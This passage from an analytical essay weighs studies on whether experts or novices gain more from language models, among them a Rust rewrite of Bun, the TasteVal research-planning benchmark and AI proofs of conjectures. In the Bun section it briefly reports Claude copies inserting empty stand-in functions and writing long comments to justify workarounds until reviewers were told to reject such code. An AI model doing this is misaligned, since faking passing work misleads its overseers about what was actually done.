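*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* is often relevant to the same argument, but its evidence is weaker. The study followed 36 students in a graduate data science course in spring 2025, with backgrounds ranging from computer science to music. In an opening exercise, they had about 15 minutes for each of four tasks and did two of them without AI. Technically experienced students scored significantly higher than novices on the tasks without AI, but the difference was not significant when students used Google's Gemini.

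In the four homework assignments that followed, all students had much more time and could use Gemini freely. Each additional point on the technical experience scale now predicted a grade about 6 points higher. Communication skills and experience with language models had no significant effect. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* concludes that experienced students seem to benefit more when they have ample time.

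The homework can't show that experienced students gained more from Gemini, because nobody did it without Gemini. Experienced students would probably have got better grades without it too, perhaps by an even wider margin. Only the timed exercise included a comparison without AI, and it suggests that novices benefited more. With so few students, though, the gap between experienced students and novices may have been almost the same with and without AI, even though it was statistically significant in only one of the two conditions.

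The study is more useful for understanding how experience might help. Experienced students wrote clearer prompts and asked Gemini to improve their plans, for example by suggesting better charts. Novices relied on it more for immediate problems such as error messages. A 90-minute demonstration improved students' prompts, but the researchers think learning to evaluate the output probably takes guided practice and feedback. These observations are approximate because a language model labelled the activity logs, and its labels were right about 75% of the time when a researcher checked them.

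### Mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

Stronger users also gained more in a randomised trial with a recent model. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes eight weeks of mathematics lessons for 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly responds with leading questions instead of solutions. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked with Gemini in pairs.

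Gemini raised test scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The gain was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation higher a pupil started. If that relationship is linear and the average effect applies to an average pupil, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06.

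The trial measured what pupils had learned, not how well they did a task with a model's help. A strong seventh-grade pupil is also far from an expert. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading ability and digital skills are the main barriers for weaker pupils, so knowledge of mathematics may not fully explain the difference. Pupils learned to use the tool differently during the trial, and questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% of the total in the first week to 90% in the last (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

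The customer support tools gave agents replies they could send almost unchanged, whereas the Kenyan owners had to carry out the advice themselves and the pupils had to work through Gemini's questions. That could explain why weaker participants gained most in customer support but not in the other studies, though the studies also differ in their models, participants and measures of success.

### Delegating a whole project

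Experts can also use models for projects they would otherwise never have started. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such project, a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Sumner had written the first version in a year, and it had grown to 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Many of its bugs came from memory-management mistakes that another language, Rust, can catch automatically.

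In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate Bun into Rust, with about 64 copies of the model working at a time. After 11 days the new version passed all the tests on every platform. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and had access to a version of Claude Fable 5 before its release.

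Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for other copies of Claude to follow. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Later, some copies began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies would reject such code.

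Three hours of explanation works out to about 7 seconds per file across 1,448 files, but it would be a long time to spend on a one-hour task. This helps explain why Sumner saved so much time while the experienced developers in METR's first trial lost time on much smaller tasks. The models used in the two cases were also more than a year apart.

Checking the translation also took unusually little effort. Bun already had tests with more than a million checks, written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Other copies of Claude reviewed the changes. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a step was inside a check meant only for debugging. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version but sometimes failed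 for users.

The new version is in use. Willison (2026) found signs of it in an installed copy of Claude Code. The time saved is less certain because it depends on Sumner's estimate that the work would have taken three engineers a year. That is roughly 750 working days, and even a tenth of it is much more than 11 days, so the estimate could be far too high without changing the conclusion. It could also be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month rewrite can end up taking more than two years because developers keep adding features to the old version.

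The larger problem is that people tend to write about the projects that worked. Bun was also a favourable case, with thorough tests and an existing program to copy. Nobody gave a novice the same model and project for comparison. The tests would have exposed many of the empty functions to a novice too, but a novice might not have known how to plan the translation. Sumner had already done a similar conversion by hand when he chose to translate everything at once.

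### Models that outperform specialists

A model can help experts even with work at the limit of their ability if it does that work better than they do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and 24 specialists planned AI research experiments. The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and predicting human preferences. The model or specialist described each experiment, and a separate coding agent ran it, so programming skill made little difference.

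At least two specialists attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a result that took the best specialist 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. Each of the model's attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as a specialist's, on average.

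Unlike much research, the tasks had quick feedback and easily verified results. A model also scores higher for reaching the specialist's result sooner, but not for going far beyond it. The leading models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency, but only about every 15 months since 2023 when measured by final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problems, so they didn't test whether models can choose good ones. That ability is harder to measure, because researchers often disagree about what is worth doing. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that experienced researchers would agree with its preferred choices 77% of the time. An expert's judgement about which question to pursue may therefore remain valuable after a model gets better at pursuing it.

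The specialists in *TasteVal* couldn't use AI to plan their experiments, so the results don't show how much they would have gained from it. A model that beats experts can help them, but it may help novices more. Suppose a model answers one kind of question correctly 95% of the time. By the earlier formula for gains in accuracy, an expert who would be right 60% of the time without it gains at least 35 percentage points, and a novice who would be right 5% of the time gains about 90. The expert gains more only if the novice wouldn't have known to ask the question or couldn't have used the answer.

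An expert who rejects too many of the model's right answers can end up less accurate than the model alone, as the dermatology physicians who used CORA did.

### Proofs of old conjectures

In mathematics, an expert's main contribution may be the question. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured, roughly, that if a formula with many yes-or-no inputs is fairly simple and its result varies enough, at least one input must noticeably influence the result. They proved that if this is true, quantum computers can't be vastly faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random data.

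The company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Its paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), includes a complete version of the proof written for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof rules out a kind of quantum advantage that most specialists hadn't expected to exist.

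The proof is important largely because of the consequences that Aaronson and Ambainis had already derived from the conjecture. This supports the idea that expertise and models are complements, but it doesn't mean that experts will always benefit. The conjecture was public, so a company with a strong enough system could build on Aaronson and Ambainis's work without involving them.

Experts also don't always know the answer already. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, so even experts could learn from the proof that a common belief in their field was wrong.

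Reading such a proof can require both expertise and a model's help. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

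Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model to state what the proof needed from one of its components, and Astra assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. Few novices would have known to ask for this. A proof checker can confirm that the result is true, but it doesn't explain why the proof works or show whether a simpler one exists. Moshkovitz suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and imagined a wonderful future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. These are one specialist's impressions on the day of the release, so they are only an early indication of what mathematicians will gain.

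### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Language models may lack some expert knowledge because it never appears in text. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that new scientific knowledge depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people use without fully putting it into words. Scientists acquire much of it by talking in small groups of specialists.

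Their main example comes from a 2014 study in which Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard type of detector couldn't work. One physicist called it professionally done, but the group recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people kept citing one another, and the paper resembled others attacking relativity. A model given only the paper's text might well rate it as credible.

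A model with web search could check some of these things, such as the author's publications and who cites the journal, but it would have more trouble supplying the physicists' sense of how much each sign mattered. Collins and Thorne also argue that models got better at certain puzzles because people had written more about them, not because the models reasoned better. This doesn't explain the new proofs, since no earlier text contained them. Their argument is stronger for questions about what a field should take seriously than for problems whose answers a computer can check. Collins and Thorne expect machines to be useful in fields such as molecular biology, where they think researchers agree so fully that progress consists of solving set puzzles.

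Tacit knowledge can make a model either less or more useful to an expert. A model can't supply the unpublished reason for a laboratory's choice of incubation time. But a microbiologist who already knows the reason can tell the model what to look for when it analyses the results, which a novice with the same data couldn't do.

Models can also recover some tacit knowledge from records of what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 written tutoring conversations in which a child made a mistake in mathematics. Each conversation came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o then wrote a guide to how the experts decided what to say. An earlier team had written a guide by interviewing four expert tutors.

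Each group had between 85 and 99 novices, who read one of the guides, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table shows the estimated gap between the experts' scores and the novices'. A negative number means the novices scored higher.

| Guide given to novices | Gap to experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
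| Guide based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, based on the conversations | −0.09 |

The guide based on conversations closed the gap, but its advantage over the interview-based guide came mainly from higher scores for caring. The two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. GPT-4o's guide explicitly told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview-based guide listed encouragement as one of many options. A model also scored the replies, although Cho and colleagues repeated the analysis with other models and had experienced tutors rate some of them.

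A model can pass some of experts' knowledge on to novices when there is a record of what the experts do. The customer support tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied did this with the chats of top performers. Tutoring by text also records nearly everything the tutor does, but physicists' conversations at a conference and the way a lab technician handles a culture usually go unrecorded.

### What would reverse the pattern

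Whether experts or novices gain more depends partly on how much skill it takes to give the model the right task. Let f be the chance that a user does this and includes the information the model needs. Let m be the chance that the model then does the task well, and b the chance that the user would have done it well alone. If a badly set task always fails and nobody corrects the model's work, then

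gain = fm − b

With E for the expert and N for the novice, the expert gains more when

m(f_E − f_N) > b_E − b_N

The left side is the expert's advantage in setting the task, multiplied by the model's reliability. The right side is the expert's advantage when working alone. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Model does a well-set task well | Task set well (novice, expert) | Done well alone (novice, expert) | Gain (novice, expert) |
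|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 90% | 100%, 100% | 30%, 80% | 60, 10 points |
| Ordinary work task | 90% | 60%, 90% | 20%, 45% | 34, 36 points |
| Large project, weaker model | 30% | 20%, 90% | 1%, 20% | 5, 7 points |
| Large project, stronger model | 90% | 20%, 90% | 1%, 20% | 17, 61 points |

Novices are most likely to gain more than experts on exam questions, because the question already sets the task. On an ordinary work task, experts are better at setting the task but also better at working without the model. These two advantages roughly cancel out, so experts and novices gain about the same amount.

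On the large project, most experts working alone would also fail or run out of time, so they have a lot to gain. Neither user gains much from the weaker model, but the expert gains more than three times as much as the novice from the stronger one. Better models could therefore widen experts' lead over novices on this kind of work, even while they help novices more with questions that are already well defined.

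An expert gains more than the formula predicts if only the expert can recognise and fix the model's failures. Good automatic tests reduce this advantage because they also help the novice. An expert who often rejects correct work may gain less.

Novices could also come to gain more than experts again. A model might help a novice set the right task by asking good questions before starting, or by following a guide drawn from experts' past work. In the last row of the table, raising the novice's chance of setting the right task from 20% to 80% would increase the novice's gain from 17 points to 71, more than the expert's. Filling the table with real numbers would require measuring how well both experts and novices set the task, how they perform alone and how they perform with a model, and none of the studies described here measured all of these.

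A microbiologist who only needs an incubation time may get it from a model just by naming the experiment, and a novice could copy the same question. Expertise matters more when the task is to analyse a year of cultures and some were contaminated but not marked in the records. The microbiologist may recognise the odd growth curves and tell the model to leave them out, while a novice may not realise that anything needs leaving out.
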